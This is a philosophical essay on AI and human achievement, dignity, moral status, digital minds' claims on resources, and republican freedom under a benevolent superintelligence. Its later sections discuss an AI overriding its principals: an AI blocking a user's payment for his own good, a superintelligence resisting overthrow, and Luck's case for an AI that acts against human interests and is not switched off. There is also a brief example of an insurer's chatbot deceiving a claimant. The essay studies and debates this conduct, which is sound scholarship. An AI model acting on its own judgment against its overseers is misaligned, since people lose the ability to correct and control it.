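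Bradford's second condition, competent causation, is harder to meet for people who work with AI. Alpöge has said that he steered his project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. He presented the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Choosing the approach was probably difficult, and he did it competently. But if competent causation requires understanding how one's work leads to the result, the proof as a whole is only partly his achievement.

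John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call the general problem an "achievement gap" in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021). Philosophers already spoke of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no human is properly to blame. In an achievement gap, something good happens and no human properly deserves the credit. Danaher and Nyholm think such gaps make work less meaningful, because achievement is one source of that meaning.

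One reply is that people have always achieved things with tools and helpers. Galileo still gets credit for discovering Jupiter's moons even though he needed a telescope, and a conductor can be a great musician without playing a note. This is a good answer for Saha, who, like a conductor, still has to know what he wants. It is weaker for the October papers. According to Woit, OpenAI produced them by giving the model simple prompts, so very little of the difficulty was left to a human. The young mathematician Kirwin Hampshire, quoted in Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, expects that prompting for new proofs will be "as auraless as ordering doordash". The size of the gap depends on how hard it remains to choose the question and direct the work, which currently varies enormously from project to project.

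### Doing something hard and being needed

Many of the grieving mathematicians can no longer find a problem whose answer depends on them. Bradford's theory can miss this loss and make their grief look mistaken, because anyone who wants difficulty can still find it.

The value of being needed is separate from the value of doing something hard. A volunteer who drives an elderly neighbour to hospital does nothing difficult, but the neighbour would miss her appointment without him. Someone who solves a hard crossword does something difficult that nobody needed. Research used to have both kinds of value. When Zaremsky made progress, he had overcome a difficulty, and other people learned something they would not have known without his group.

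In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which almost nobody is needed in this way. He distinguishes "shallow redundancy", in which machines do all the paid work, from "deep redundancy", in which much of what people do in their free time also loses its practical point. For example, someone who loses her job might plan to spend her days getting fit, but if a pill made her just as fit, she would need another reason to go to the gym. Bostrom thinks that people in such a world could still have purposes. They could set goals that count only if they reach them by their own efforts, as players of games do. They could also do things because other people care who does them, as when a girl wants her father to read her a story even if someone else would read it better.

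People take marathons and crosswords seriously even though they chose these goals and could drop them without harming anyone. The objection that chosen goals are only make-believe has more force against a whole life of them. Lee could have kept trying to win human tournaments, but he stopped because he wanted to show other players something they needed to see, and nobody can create that need just by choosing a goal.

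There is a strong argument that being needed shouldn't matter so much. A doctor who has spent years treating a disease ought to be glad when a vaccine eliminates it, even though nobody will need her skill again. If she were sorry, she would be putting her own importance ahead of her patients' health. Likewise, it would be wrong to withhold useful results merely to keep mathematicians necessary. But the doctor may still have lost something, just as some parents are glad when a child learns to tie her own shoes and also miss being asked. Mathematicians have less to console them, because settling a conjecture in pure mathematics improves hardly anyone's life, and much of the benefit was the understanding people gained while working on it. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports on a September open letter in which twenty-five leading mathematicians made a related point, describing problem-solving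 as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

### How far games can stand for paid work

Chess and Go show that people can still value a difficult skill when machines are far better at it. Spectators want to see which person wins, and an engine cannot provide that. But these games are a poor guide to whether people will still be needed, because nobody ever needed a chess game won in the way that a hospital needs its accounts done. Someone who buys a bridge design only wants one that works, whether a person or a machine produced it.

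Mental calculation shows what happens to a skill when people don't have contests separate from machines. Noahpinion's author had a great-uncle who, more often than not, could multiply large numbers in his head faster than the author could with a calculator. Employers once valued such people highly. They are now a curiosity because the demand for mental calculation has gone, though the skill is as hard as it was.

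Mathematics lies somewhere between the two. In *Requiem for a Field?*, Woit doubts that it can follow chess. Human chess survived because players compete without engines, but he expects mathematics to resemble a chess world where everyone uses an engine and some players don't admit it. Winning in that world would mean something quite different. Mathematicians could say which proofs they found unaided, but proofs are much harder to police than tournaments, and a university that wants results has little reason to try.

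Unlike board games, mathematics also uses up its problems, because once a conjecture has a published proof, nobody else can be the first to prove it. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that good conjectures are a limited resource. People used to come up with new ones while struggling with old ones, so a machine that skips the struggle may use them up faster than anyone replaces them. According to The Week, some researchers have stopped listing open conjectures at the end of their papers, and others publish early for fear that an AI will get there first.

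Young mathematicians learn by working on open problems that are hard enough to teach them something and easy enough to solve. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* extends Tao's worries about mathematics to other occupations in which beginners learn by doing real tasks. A Go student can train against opponents of her own strength for as long as she likes, but a junior lawyer learns by drafting contracts that clients need. If the firm gives those contracts to an AI, it will need another reason to pay her while she learns.

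## Whether human worth depends on being the most capable

A junior lawyer who loses her work to an AI still has a right to a fair trial, and a doctor will treat her after a car crash no matter how well she drafts contracts. Most people believe that everyone has a basic worth that doesn't depend on how useful they are. But philosophers who try to explain this worth often point to abilities, such as reason, that set humans apart from other animals. If humans owe their special status to those abilities, an AI with more of them might take that status from them.

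The usual word for this worth is "dignity", which had no settled use in this sense until about 1830 to 1850. Before then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it mainly meant an elevated rank that some people had and others lacked. The newer meaning was normal by 1948, when the Universal Declaration of Human Rights referred to everyone's "inherent dignity". The older meanings are still in use, and AI threatens some of the kinds of dignity they describe more than others.

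### Four kinds of dignity

Immanuel Kant contrasted dignity with price. In the passage that McManus quotes in *Kant's Theory of Human Dignity*, things that serve general human needs, such as skill and diligence at work, have a "market price", and things that suit somebody's taste, such as wit and lively imagination, have a "fancy price". Anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but a being with dignity has no equivalent. Kant reserved inner worth for such things as keeping promises and being kind on principle. A superintelligence could therefore reduce the price of skill, and perhaps of wit, to almost nothing without affecting dignity in Kant's sense.

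For Kant, dignity belongs to a capacity, not a species. *The Peculiar Idea of Respect for a Capacity* (Dean, 2021) discusses Allen Wood's reading, on which dignity belongs to rational nature, which includes the capacities to set goals according to reason and to give oneself moral laws. An AI with these capacities would also have dignity, and no human would have less as a result. No one's conduct can destroy this dignity, but people can disregard it by treating someone merely as a means. For example, an insurer does this if its chatbot keeps a claimant talking with false promises until her deadline has passed.

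The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, keeps the old idea of dignity as high rank but gives that rank to everyone, as "nobility for the common man". He compares it with the office of a judge. Her status consists of a role with powers and responsibilities, and narrower rules, such as the ban on contempt of court, protect it. A cleverer barrister in her court doesn't outrank her, and a cleverer machine wouldn't either, because she doesn't hold her office by being the cleverest person there.

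Legislators could take such a rank away. Suppose a state let an AI decide criminal cases from the case file and stopped hearing the accused, because hearings made verdicts less accurate. Innocent people would go to prison less often, but everyone would lose the standing to answer a charge in person. Waldron recalls Hannah Arendt's account of ancient Athens, where free male citizens were equals because the law gave them equal votes and an equal right to speak, whatever their natural differences. People could likewise keep an equal high rank alongside a superintelligence, as long as they kept the institutions that confer it.

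Dignity can also mean a way of carrying oneself. Waldron mentions upright bearing, self-possession, and presenting oneself as someone to be reckoned with. Suzy Killmister's theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connects personal dignity with living up to standards one finds ennobling. The arrival of a more capable AI can by itself damage this kind of dignity. It led Lee Sedol to play in ways that went against his own beliefs about Go. A carpenter who thinks it shameful to live on other people's money will fail by his own standard if nobody will pay for his work. He could adopt another standard, but people can't always do that at will.

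Employers and officials can damage a person's bearing more directly. Waldron reads the legal bans on degrading treatment as protecting at least some self-control and self-possession, even for people in police custody. Even software with no intelligence makes self-possession hard for a warehouse worker when it times her visits to the toilet.

Michael Rosen adds respectful treatment as a separate kind of dignity. The company director didn't receive it when her doctors discussed her body like a piece of equipment. Whether an AI treats people respectfully depends very little on how capable it is. A superintelligent nurse could talk to an old man as if he were a toddler, or explain his choices to him more patiently than any human nurse has time to.

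George Kateb's idea of human "stature" does depend on humans being the most impressive. He distinguishes the status of individual people from the stature of the human species, which he thinks is beyond comparison with that of any other species. A superintelligence would make this claim harder to defend, even if it didn't count as a species. The philosopher Will Kymlicka has criticised the habit of defending human rights by placing humans above animals. If he is right, people could lose the flattering belief in human stature without losing anything their rights depend on.

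In 1672, the natural law theorist Samuel Pufendorf wrote that the best answer to an insult was "I am not a Dog but a Man as well as yourself". The speaker claims to be both better than a dog and equal to the person insulting him. The second claim is the one that answers the insult, which would be no more justified if dogs turned out to be cleverer than either man.

### Whether the word is too vague

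Dignity has so many meanings that the word is easy to misuse. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in *Dignity is a useless concept* (2003) that appeals to dignity in medical ethics added nothing to respect for persons or their autonomy. The psychologist Steven Pinker went further in *The Stupidity of Dignity* (2008), observing that people willingly give up dignity for other goods, as when they have a colonoscopy for their health. In a passage that Waldron quotes, he also accused dignity's defenders of contradicting themselves by saying both that slavery is wrong because it takes away someone's dignity and that nothing, not even slavery, can take it away.

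Waldron answers by comparing dignity to freedom. A man can be free in law and still be in chains, because someone enslaved him by mistake or refused to release him. So people can consistently say that all men are born free and complain that many were born slaves, though Jeremy Bentham used to mock them for it. In the same way, "dignity" can refer both to a status and to the demand that others respect it. The colonoscopy example isn't a contradiction either once we separate the four meanings. The patient gives up some dignified bearing for an hour, but she would still have a serious complaint if the staff laughed at her.

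In *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) renew the criticism that dignity is a vague concept, using recent examples. They found that the European Union's AI Act uses the word six times without defining it, and that a United Nations report links it to concerns ranging from nudging to AI-assisted targeting. Writers have appealed to dignity both to support and to oppose robots that care for old people. In debates about autonomous weapons, critics often say that being killed by a machine violates a soldier's dignity. But if nothing can remove a person's worth, the killing can at most show that somebody treated the soldier as though he had none.

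Rueda and colleagues advise people to name the more concrete reason that "dignity" stands for, such as equality, autonomy or avoiding harm. This is good advice for most disputes. A family that objects to a care robot may fear that their grandmother will be lonely, or that the robot will film her in the bath. More visitors would help with the loneliness and covering the camera would prevent the filming, but arguing about dignity could delay both.

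The substitution doesn't always work, though. Suppose the grandmother agreed to have the robot, and it keeps her safe but calls her "good girl" whenever she finishes her soup. She is no less free than before, and nobody has harmed her in any ordinary way. She could still object that it addresses her as a lesser sort of person. "Disrespect" would describe this about as well as "dignity" does, but we would then have to say what about her deserves respect, which is the question theories of dignity try to answer.

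### Worth as a gift from God

Pope Leo XIV took up the subject in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that this was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the condition of workers under industrial capitalism. Soon after his election in 2025, Leo XIV had told the cardinals that he chose his name partly because Leo XIII had faced the first industrial revolution, and that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

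According to Rueda and colleagues, the Christian tradition holds that humans have dignity simply because God created them in his image. The Vatican applied this idea to AI in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note published in January 2025. The note says a person's worth comes from being created by God and doesn't depend on skills, achievements or success. It warns that comparing human intelligence too closely with AI encourages people to value one another for the work they can do. It also says AI can perform tasks but can't think, partly because it has no body and lacks the human heart's openness to truth and goodness.

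In 1950 Turing considered the objection that God has given an immortal soul to every human but to no machine, so no machine can think. He replied that this view would seriously limit God's power, since God could presumably give a soul to an elephant if its brain were good enough to need one. He added that building thinking machines would be no more irreverent than having children, since in both cases people would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

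Someone who accepts Turing's reply can keep the Church's account of human worth. If God gave people their worth, he doesn't take it back when a machine learns to think. Christians have in any case long believed in minds superior to their own. Thomas Aquinas held that angels have a more perfect intellect than humans and, in that respect, bear God's image more perfectly. He didn't conclude that humans lacked worth. (Nor did angels compete with anyone for work.)

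The religious account also easily includes newborn babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities, who are hard to include in accounts that base worth on the ability to reason. But it can persuade only people who believe in God. It may also be more recent than it seems, though that wouldn't make it wrong. According to the historian Bonnie Kent, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, medieval Christian scholars discussed both dignity and the image of God but didn't combine them into the modern idea of a basic worth that everyone shares.

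### Equality above a threshold

John Rawls offered a secular alternative in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), based on what he called a range property. Things have a range property equally if they fall within a certain range of some other property, however much they differ within that range. For example, all points inside a circle are equally inside it, though some are nearer the centre. Rawls applied this idea to the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of one's own good. He held that everyone who has this capacity to a certain minimum degree has a claim to equal justice, and he included infants because they have the potential to develop it.

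Suppose a being has full moral status if its capacity reaches a certain threshold, and otherwise lacks it. A person with twice the required capacity and a superintelligence with 1,000 times the required capacity would then have the same status. The machine's arrival changes neither the person's capacity nor the threshold, so her status doesn't change.

Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, answers the objection that it is arbitrary to care whether someone is above the line but not how far above it she is. He argues that society constructs a person's status and ought to base it on the range property alone. He accepts that the underlying capacities vary but thinks there are moral reasons to ignore the variation. One is what he calls opacity respect, the idea that we respect people as agents by declining to examine and grade the capacities that make them agents.

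Voting shows the appeal of the view that people's worth doesn't depend on their abilities. Officials in the American South once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. The tests were fraudulent, but even an honest test would have been insulting, because citizens shouldn't have to prove how well they reason in order to vote.

AI could make opacity harder to maintain. An employer could ask a model to read an applicant's messages and score her self-control, or a court could ask it to estimate how rational a defendant is. These scores would be cheap to produce and might be accurate, so people would know much more about the differences that Carter wants them to ignore. A superintelligence wouldn't lower anyone's status just by existing, but institutions that used it to rank people's capacities could undermine the practice that keeps their status equal.

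Opacity respect also leaves a gap in the argument, since we can have good reasons not to look at a difference that does matter. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, rejects another way of filling the gap, which is to say that differences above the threshold are mere contingencies and so can't affect status. He argues instead that we owe human beings a certain basic moral attitude because they have moral status, and that this attitude explains why variations above the threshold don't matter. This describes quite well how decent people regard one another, but it gives less help to someone who doubts that the attitude is fitting.

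As Galeotti (2018) explains, Andrea Sangiovanni provisionally assumes that people are equals and asks what is wrong with violating their equality, rather than searching for a property they all share. His answer relies on the idea that people need an integral sense of self, which others can attack by treating them as inferiors. On this approach, what machines can do hardly matters. An employer who makes his cleaner eat her lunch on the floor wrongs her by how he treats her, and he would wrong her just as much if a superintelligence ran his accounts.

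### A second threshold

If a threshold separates persons from mice, there might be a higher one that humans don't reach. Jeff McMahan, Allen Buchanan, Thomas Douglas and Nicholas Agar have debated this possibility, mainly for humans who enhance their own minds. Their arguments also apply to machines.

The possibility matters because moral status partly determines whom we may sacrifice. Many people think a surgeon may kill a pig to save a human patient, but almost nobody thinks she may kill one human to save five others. If superintelligences stood as far above people in moral status as people stand above pigs, it might be permissible to kill a person to save several superintelligences.

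Buchanan doubts that any status above personhood exists. He thinks of persons as beings that can respond to reasons and take part in practices of mutual accountability. A being that did these things far better than we do would still be a person. Nobody has given a convincing description of what would put a being in a higher category.

Agar replies that we shouldn't expect to be able to describe what would give a being higher status than humans. A mouse has no concept of moral reasoning, so it couldn't say what gives humans a higher status than mice, and we might be in the same position. This is a good reason not to rule out higher status completely, but it is no reason to believe that any particular machine has it. The same argument would also support a third threshold, and a fourth. We would also be unwise to accept a company's word that its own product had passed such a threshold.

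Douglas thinks that Buchanan's reply fails, but he offers another. He argues that higher beings might make ordinary people less immune to permissible harm, but would be more immune themselves, so the overall distribution of immunity need not get worse. He may be right from an impartial point of view, but people who had lost some of their immunity could hardly see this as a reason to welcome higher beings.

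Shelly Kagan's view lets moral status vary by degrees, so it doesn't need a second threshold. According to Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Kagan holds that the weight of an interest depends on the status of the being that has it, and that status depends on psychological attributes and potentials. If a superintelligence had ten times a person's status, its mild headache would count as much as mild headaches in ten people. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient", and they acknowledge that the possibility of such a being is controversial.

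Thomas Christiano (2014) leaves the question open, even for differences among humans. He thinks egalitarians who recognise unequal rationality have two options. They can accept that greater rationality brings a higher status in one respect while people remain equal in another, or they can treat differences above the threshold like differences in natural talent, which call for some redistribution but leave status equal. If we extend the second option to AI, a superintelligence's abilities would be a reason for it to share what it produces, but not a reason for people to defer to it. The second option seems better to me in the ordinary human case, and it fits how we treat gifted people. For example, a surgeon pays more tax than a porter but has no stronger claim to a kidney transplant.

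### Equal status and unequal claims

Digital minds could have larger claims on resources than people even if their moral status were equal. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might need no house and never fall ill, and on fast hardware it might live through thousands of years of experience in one year. Its makers might also design it to feel pleasure without growing bored. In one of their examples, the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for one month of human life. All this assumes that digital minds can have well-being, which nobody knows.

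Suppose ten units of resources are to be shared between a person, who gets 1 unit of welfare from each, and a digital mind, which gets 100. Giving a unit to the person instead of the digital mind lowers total welfare by 99. A rule that maximises total welfare therefore gives everything to the digital mind, even though it counts a unit of welfare the same whoever has it. Other rules divide the resources very differently.

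| Rule | Units to person | Units to digital mind | Person's welfare | Digital mind's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total welfare | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Share resources equally | 5 | 5 | 5 | 500 |
| Secure 3 units of welfare for each, then maximise the total | 3 | 7 | 3 | 700 |
| Make the worse-off as well off as possible | 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The third rule is a version of sufficiency, the principle that everyone should have enough. Harry Frankfurt supports this kind of principle in *Equality and Respect*, arguing that what is bad about a bad life is that it is bad, not that other people have better ones. On this view, a person with enough would have no complaint that the digital mind was 200 times better off. The fourth rule, equalising welfare, gives almost everything to the person, because the digital mind needs so little to do well.

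A more moderate rule gives extra weight to the worse-off without ignoring everyone else, but we have to specify how much weight, because the result depends on it. If we maximise the sum of the square roots of the two welfare levels, the person gets only about 0.1 units, whereas if we maximise the sum of their logarithms, she gets five.

Even equalising welfare, the rule that favours the person most, can leave her with very little if there are enough digital minds. With 900 of them instead of one, she gets one unit, and with a million she gets a thousandth of a unit. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one digital mind outweighing a human with many doing so collectively. These are different problems and call for different protections. Giving priority to the worse-off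 helps against a single very efficient mind, but against a million copies people would need limits on copying, or a share that doesn't shrink as the population grows.

Rules about ownership would also block the transfer. Many people think that giving away one's possessions is generous but not obligatory, and that taking someone else's is wrong even if it would do more good. Under these rules, if the person owns five of the ten units, she may keep them. But the rules protect only people who own something, and those who have lost their jobs to AI may depend on public money. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income in a world where digital minds qualify for it and multiply quickly. If everyone received the same payment, it would have to fall towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which might be far too little for a human.

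States could reserve the payments for humans, much as they now spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom don't dismiss this, but they ask whether favouring humans over minds of equal status would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. An appeal to community might not exclude digital minds either, because people may have closer ties to their AI assistant than to a stranger on the other side of the world.

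Agar concludes from such arguments that people have reason not to create these beings. One could support him with the principle that morality requires us to make existing people happy but doesn't require us to create happy people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of this principle would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. A weaker version, which gives existing people some extra weight, avoids that result but also gives less support to a complete ban on creating these beings.

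Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99% of all resources and humans got 0.01%, a utilitarian would consider this almost perfect. Humans might be nearly as pleased, provided digital minds made the world far richer. In the ten-unit example, 0.01% is a thousandth of a unit, and the person would starve. If digital minds raised the total from ten units to a million, she would get 100 units, ten times everything there was before. Her share would depend on growth and on the digital minds continuing to honour an agreement, rather than being guaranteed by her equal status.

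### Personhood for machines

The law already recognises many persons who aren't human. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ship, which a court can arrest and claimants can sue when its owner is abroad or hiding behind shell companies. In 2017 New Zealand gave legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which local Māori regard as an ancestor. Some people fear that being a person would count for less if the law recognised AI systems as persons, but recognising ships and the river didn't make sailors or New Zealanders any less persons.

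Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community can assign separately. They imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. If it harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. The law could make the AI itself answerable, so that a court could seize its money or shut it down, without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

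It helps to consider rights separately, because some lose value as more beings hold them and others don't. A prisoner's right not to be tortured protects her equally well whether ten million or ten billion others share it. But if a country with one million human voters enfranchised nine million digital minds, the human share of the vote would fall from all of it to a tenth. So the fear of dilution is reasonable for votes and public money, but it is a poor reason to deny a conscious machine protection from cruelty.

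Dilution might also be psychological. The experiments on AI-induced dehumanisation suggest that calling an AI a person could make people see one another as less human, even if nobody's rights changed. But this evidence is only indirect, because the experiments varied what the machines seemed able to do, not their legal status.

A more basic objection to Leibo and colleagues' approach is that it leaves unclear what would be mistaken about a community that withdrew personhood from humans who had stopped being useful. They regard personhood as something that communities confer because it is useful, and they reject the search for a fact about a being that makes it a person. They could correctly reply that human rights have always depended on recognition in practice. But people who fought slavery said that the law was wrong about the enslaved, which is hard to say if no fact about the enslaved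 made them persons. Carter's theory has an advantage here because, although he also thinks that society constructs status, he ties it to a capacity that people have whether or not anyone finds them useful.

The same capacity could give some machines a claim to equal treatment. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. But they think different rules might be fair for beings that can copy themselves. If humans could copy themselves, we would probably change the constitution to stop candidates from winning elections with their own duplicates, perhaps by making each person share one vote with all her copies. A similar rule for digital minds would stop them from outvoting everyone else. But each of a thousand copies would then have a thousandth of a citizen's vote,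 even though it might think and suffer as much as any citizen.

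## Whether people could be free under a benevolent superintelligence

A citizen's vote protects her only if the government has to obey the result. Suppose a superintelligence held an election every four years, carried out the winners' programme and never harmed anyone, but had the power to ignore the next election. People under it might have good lives and equal rights, yet philosophers disagree about whether they would be free.

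People would be free under a benevolent superintelligence according to the negative view of liberty, made famous by Isaiah Berlin, which holds that a person is free as long as nobody stops her from doing things. *Digital Domination* (2025), a paper on AI and political freedom, defends a rival tradition called republicanism, named after the Roman republic and unrelated to the American party. Republicans think that domination makes people unfree even when nobody interferes with them. Their standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets him go where he pleases but could change his mind at any time.

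### Pettit's three conditions

The philosopher Philip Pettit has done more than anyone to revive this tradition. According to his book *Republicanism* (1997), one agent dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It is able to interfere.
2. It can do so arbitrarily, meaning at its own pleasure.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other is otherwise able to make.

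Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains these terms more fully. Someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it (for instance, by attaching a penalty), or misrepresenting it through lies or manipulation. A credible threat to do any of these also counts as interference. Power is arbitrary when nothing checks it, however sensibly its holder behaves. A landlord who can evict tenants at will has arbitrary power over them even if he has never evicted anyone without good reason. The most important choices are the basic liberties, which people need to flourish in their society, such as where to live and whom to associate with.

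In one of Pettit's examples, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. She speaks with her employer's permission, so she has latitude but not liberty. She is still much better off than a slave, since her employer has no say over where she lives or whom she marries. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, domination comes in degrees, and a person can suffer it even if nobody has total power over her.

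Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to decide how much protection is enough. People pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to be fearful or deferential because of the other's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have good reason for fear or deference, whatever they actually feel. A timid man who fears a harmless neighbour may still pass. A slave fails however brave he is, and so would someone whose AI hid its control over her, even though she wouldn't know it. People can pass without complete protection. A rich man might have the means to ruin his neighbour, but if everyone would shun him for it, the neighbour may have no good reason to defer to him.

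### Sparrow's argument about pets

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, welcomed the idea in 2015, saying that we want to be the family pet. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that we shouldn't want this, however kind the owner is. He criticizes the hope that engineers can make superintelligence safe by making it friendly, so that it stays sympathetic to people and takes account of their interests.

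His argument, in a version adapted from a reply by the philosopher Morgan Luck, runs as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

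The comparison with pets supports the third premise. A dog may be free to roam the house, but its owner can shut the door whenever she likes. Sparrow says that even such a dog is enslaved. That claim is too strong, but the argument needs only the weaker claim that the dog's freedom to roam depends on its owner's goodwill.

The conclusion is also too strong for the premises if people should want other things besides freedom. Sparrow allows that people should agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, though the benefits would have to be spectacular. A fairer reading of his argument is therefore that a friendly superintelligence would deprive people of something very important, which gives them a strong reason to stop research that might produce one.

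Sparrow considers three ways in which a friendly AI might avoid dominating anyone. The simplest is that it would interfere only when this was good for people. He answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power is compatible with freedom only if people could resist it. Republican thinkers have long said the same about kind masters. Benevolence also leaves open whose idea of a person's good the AI would follow. If a man wants to spend his savings on a yacht and an AI blocks the payment because it predicts he will regret it, the AI has overruled him even if its prediction is right.

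A better suggestion is that the AI would ask people what they wanted and then do it, like a civil service carrying out the decisions of a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he says power must be "hostage to reason", meaning that the powerful must listen and give reasons, and that people must be able to stop them if the reasons don't convince. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that it would use its abilities to defeat any attempt to overthrow it. If so, the AI would be unaccountable even if it consulted everyone, like a government that can't lose an election.

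When an ordinary institution has too much power, republicans recommend reforming it, for example by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that if the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, there is no institution to reform. Central banks and courts, by contrast, can be independent without dominating people because those who appoint them remain capable enough to monitor and overrule them. The paper concludes that Pettit's idea of contesting a decision probably needs new theory before it can apply to an opponent that vastly outperforms everyone contesting it.

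But a machine could be more able than people without having power over them, as Turing's obedient machine would be. Sparrow's argument assumes that people could not keep a superintelligence under that kind of control, an assumption he calls an article of faith in the literature on superintelligence. If engineers found a reliable way to confine a superintelligence, or to let people overrule it, his fourth premise would be false.

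The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI whose motives are fixed so that it will never want to harm people. He replies that it could still harm them if it wanted to, so they would remain at its mercy. People would be free only if its design made it impossible for it to want to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something with hardwired desires would be a genuine agent. Fixing its motives would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of people's interests.

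In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) gives a good answer to the doubt about agency. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. A superintelligence might likewise be an agent even if it were incapable of some desires.

If the limit really held, people would probably have nothing to complain of. A dam above a town holds back enough water to drown everyone, so the residents have good reason to inspect it. They have no reason to flatter it, because it has no wishes. An AI that couldn't want to hurt people would be dangerous in the same way, because it might malfunction. Pettit's definition doesn't clearly settle whether it would also dominate them. He says a dominating agent could interfere if it came to want to, but this AI could never come to want to. Sparrow himself admits that the case pushes republican intuitions to their limits.

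An AI with fixed motives might free people from its own will while leaving them subject to whoever chose those motives. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that replacing officials with automated systems can make people freer, because a red-light camera has no will and nobody needs to win its favor. A police officer with broad discretion to search people has power over them, even if she uses it well. But Sparks and Jayaram accept that software can pass on its owners' power. If a bank's managers design a lending program to serve the bank, and customers can't contest its decisions, the program carries out the managers' will.

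Sparrow thinks that people would also fail the eyeball test, because they would know that they survived only because the AI allowed it. They would therefore have an incentive to pander to it, and would find it harder to make plans while worrying about how it might react. This is plausible for an AI that rewards flattery. If its treatment of people didn't depend on what they said about it, pandering would gain them nothing, though they might still have reason to fear it and so might still fail the test.

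### Luck's defence of a benevolent dominator

Luck replies to Sparrow by putting God in the place of the superintelligence. Suppose God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, as the philosopher Richard Swinburne conceives him. God could interfere in anybody's choices, and people could neither control his interference nor overthrow him. His listening to prayers wouldn't change this, and few people would expect to look God in the eye as an equal. So if Sparrow's premises are true, people should not want God to exist.

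Luck expects many people to find this conclusion unacceptable, including some who don't believe in God but would like him to exist. They must reject at least one premise, and he suggests rejecting the first. Even Pettit wrote that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he described, though Luck grants that this may have been a figure of speech.

A committed republican could accept the conclusion and say that God's existence would be bad for freedom. She could still want God to exist because she hopes to see her dead parents again. That would show that she values something more than being free of domination, but she could still mind being dominated, just as someone can take a well-paid job under a tyrannical boss and still mind the tyranny.

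God and AI also differ in how people could know that they are good. Swinburne's God is good as a consequence of his other attributes, so he could not turn out to be cruel, whereas an AI's goodness would depend on whether its engineers had done their work properly. People also decide whether to build an AI, but have no say in whether God exists. Luck also draws a parallel with a benevolent alien civilisation advanced enough to interfere on Earth if it chose to. He finds it suspect to wish that no such civilisation existed. This is fair, but one can be glad that the aliens exist without inviting them to take charge.

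His argument against the first premise doesn't depend on religion. He describes two possible futures. In both, people use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves, become decadent despite the AI's efforts, and decide to protect their luxury by attacking every alien civilisation that has or nearly has a superintelligence. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack.

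The future in which the AI stops the attack is clearly better, and most republicans could agree. The aliens don't want to be dominated either, so republicans who care about everyone's freedom have no reason to protect humanity's freedom to enslave the galaxy. But while the story is a reason for someone to be able to prevent an atrocity, it isn't yet a reason to give anyone unchecked power. The police stop people from committing murder every day, and courts and elected governments can overrule the police.

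Luck could reply that a human check on the AI would be useless in his story, because the humans would use it to switch off the AI and carry on with the attack. This is the best point for his view. A republican could answer that the aliens should share the check, since they have as much at stake. But the aliens may not know about the attack until it is too late, and an AI that could act only after everyone affected had been heard would sometimes fail to save them.

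Luck concludes from this that people should want "optimal" freedom rather than the greatest possible freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when this is right. Such a dominator would not correct every wrong. Luck thinks it should stop a parent who burns a child with a cigarette, but not one who scolds a child slightly too harshly, because then the loss of freedom would outweigh the good that interfering achieved.

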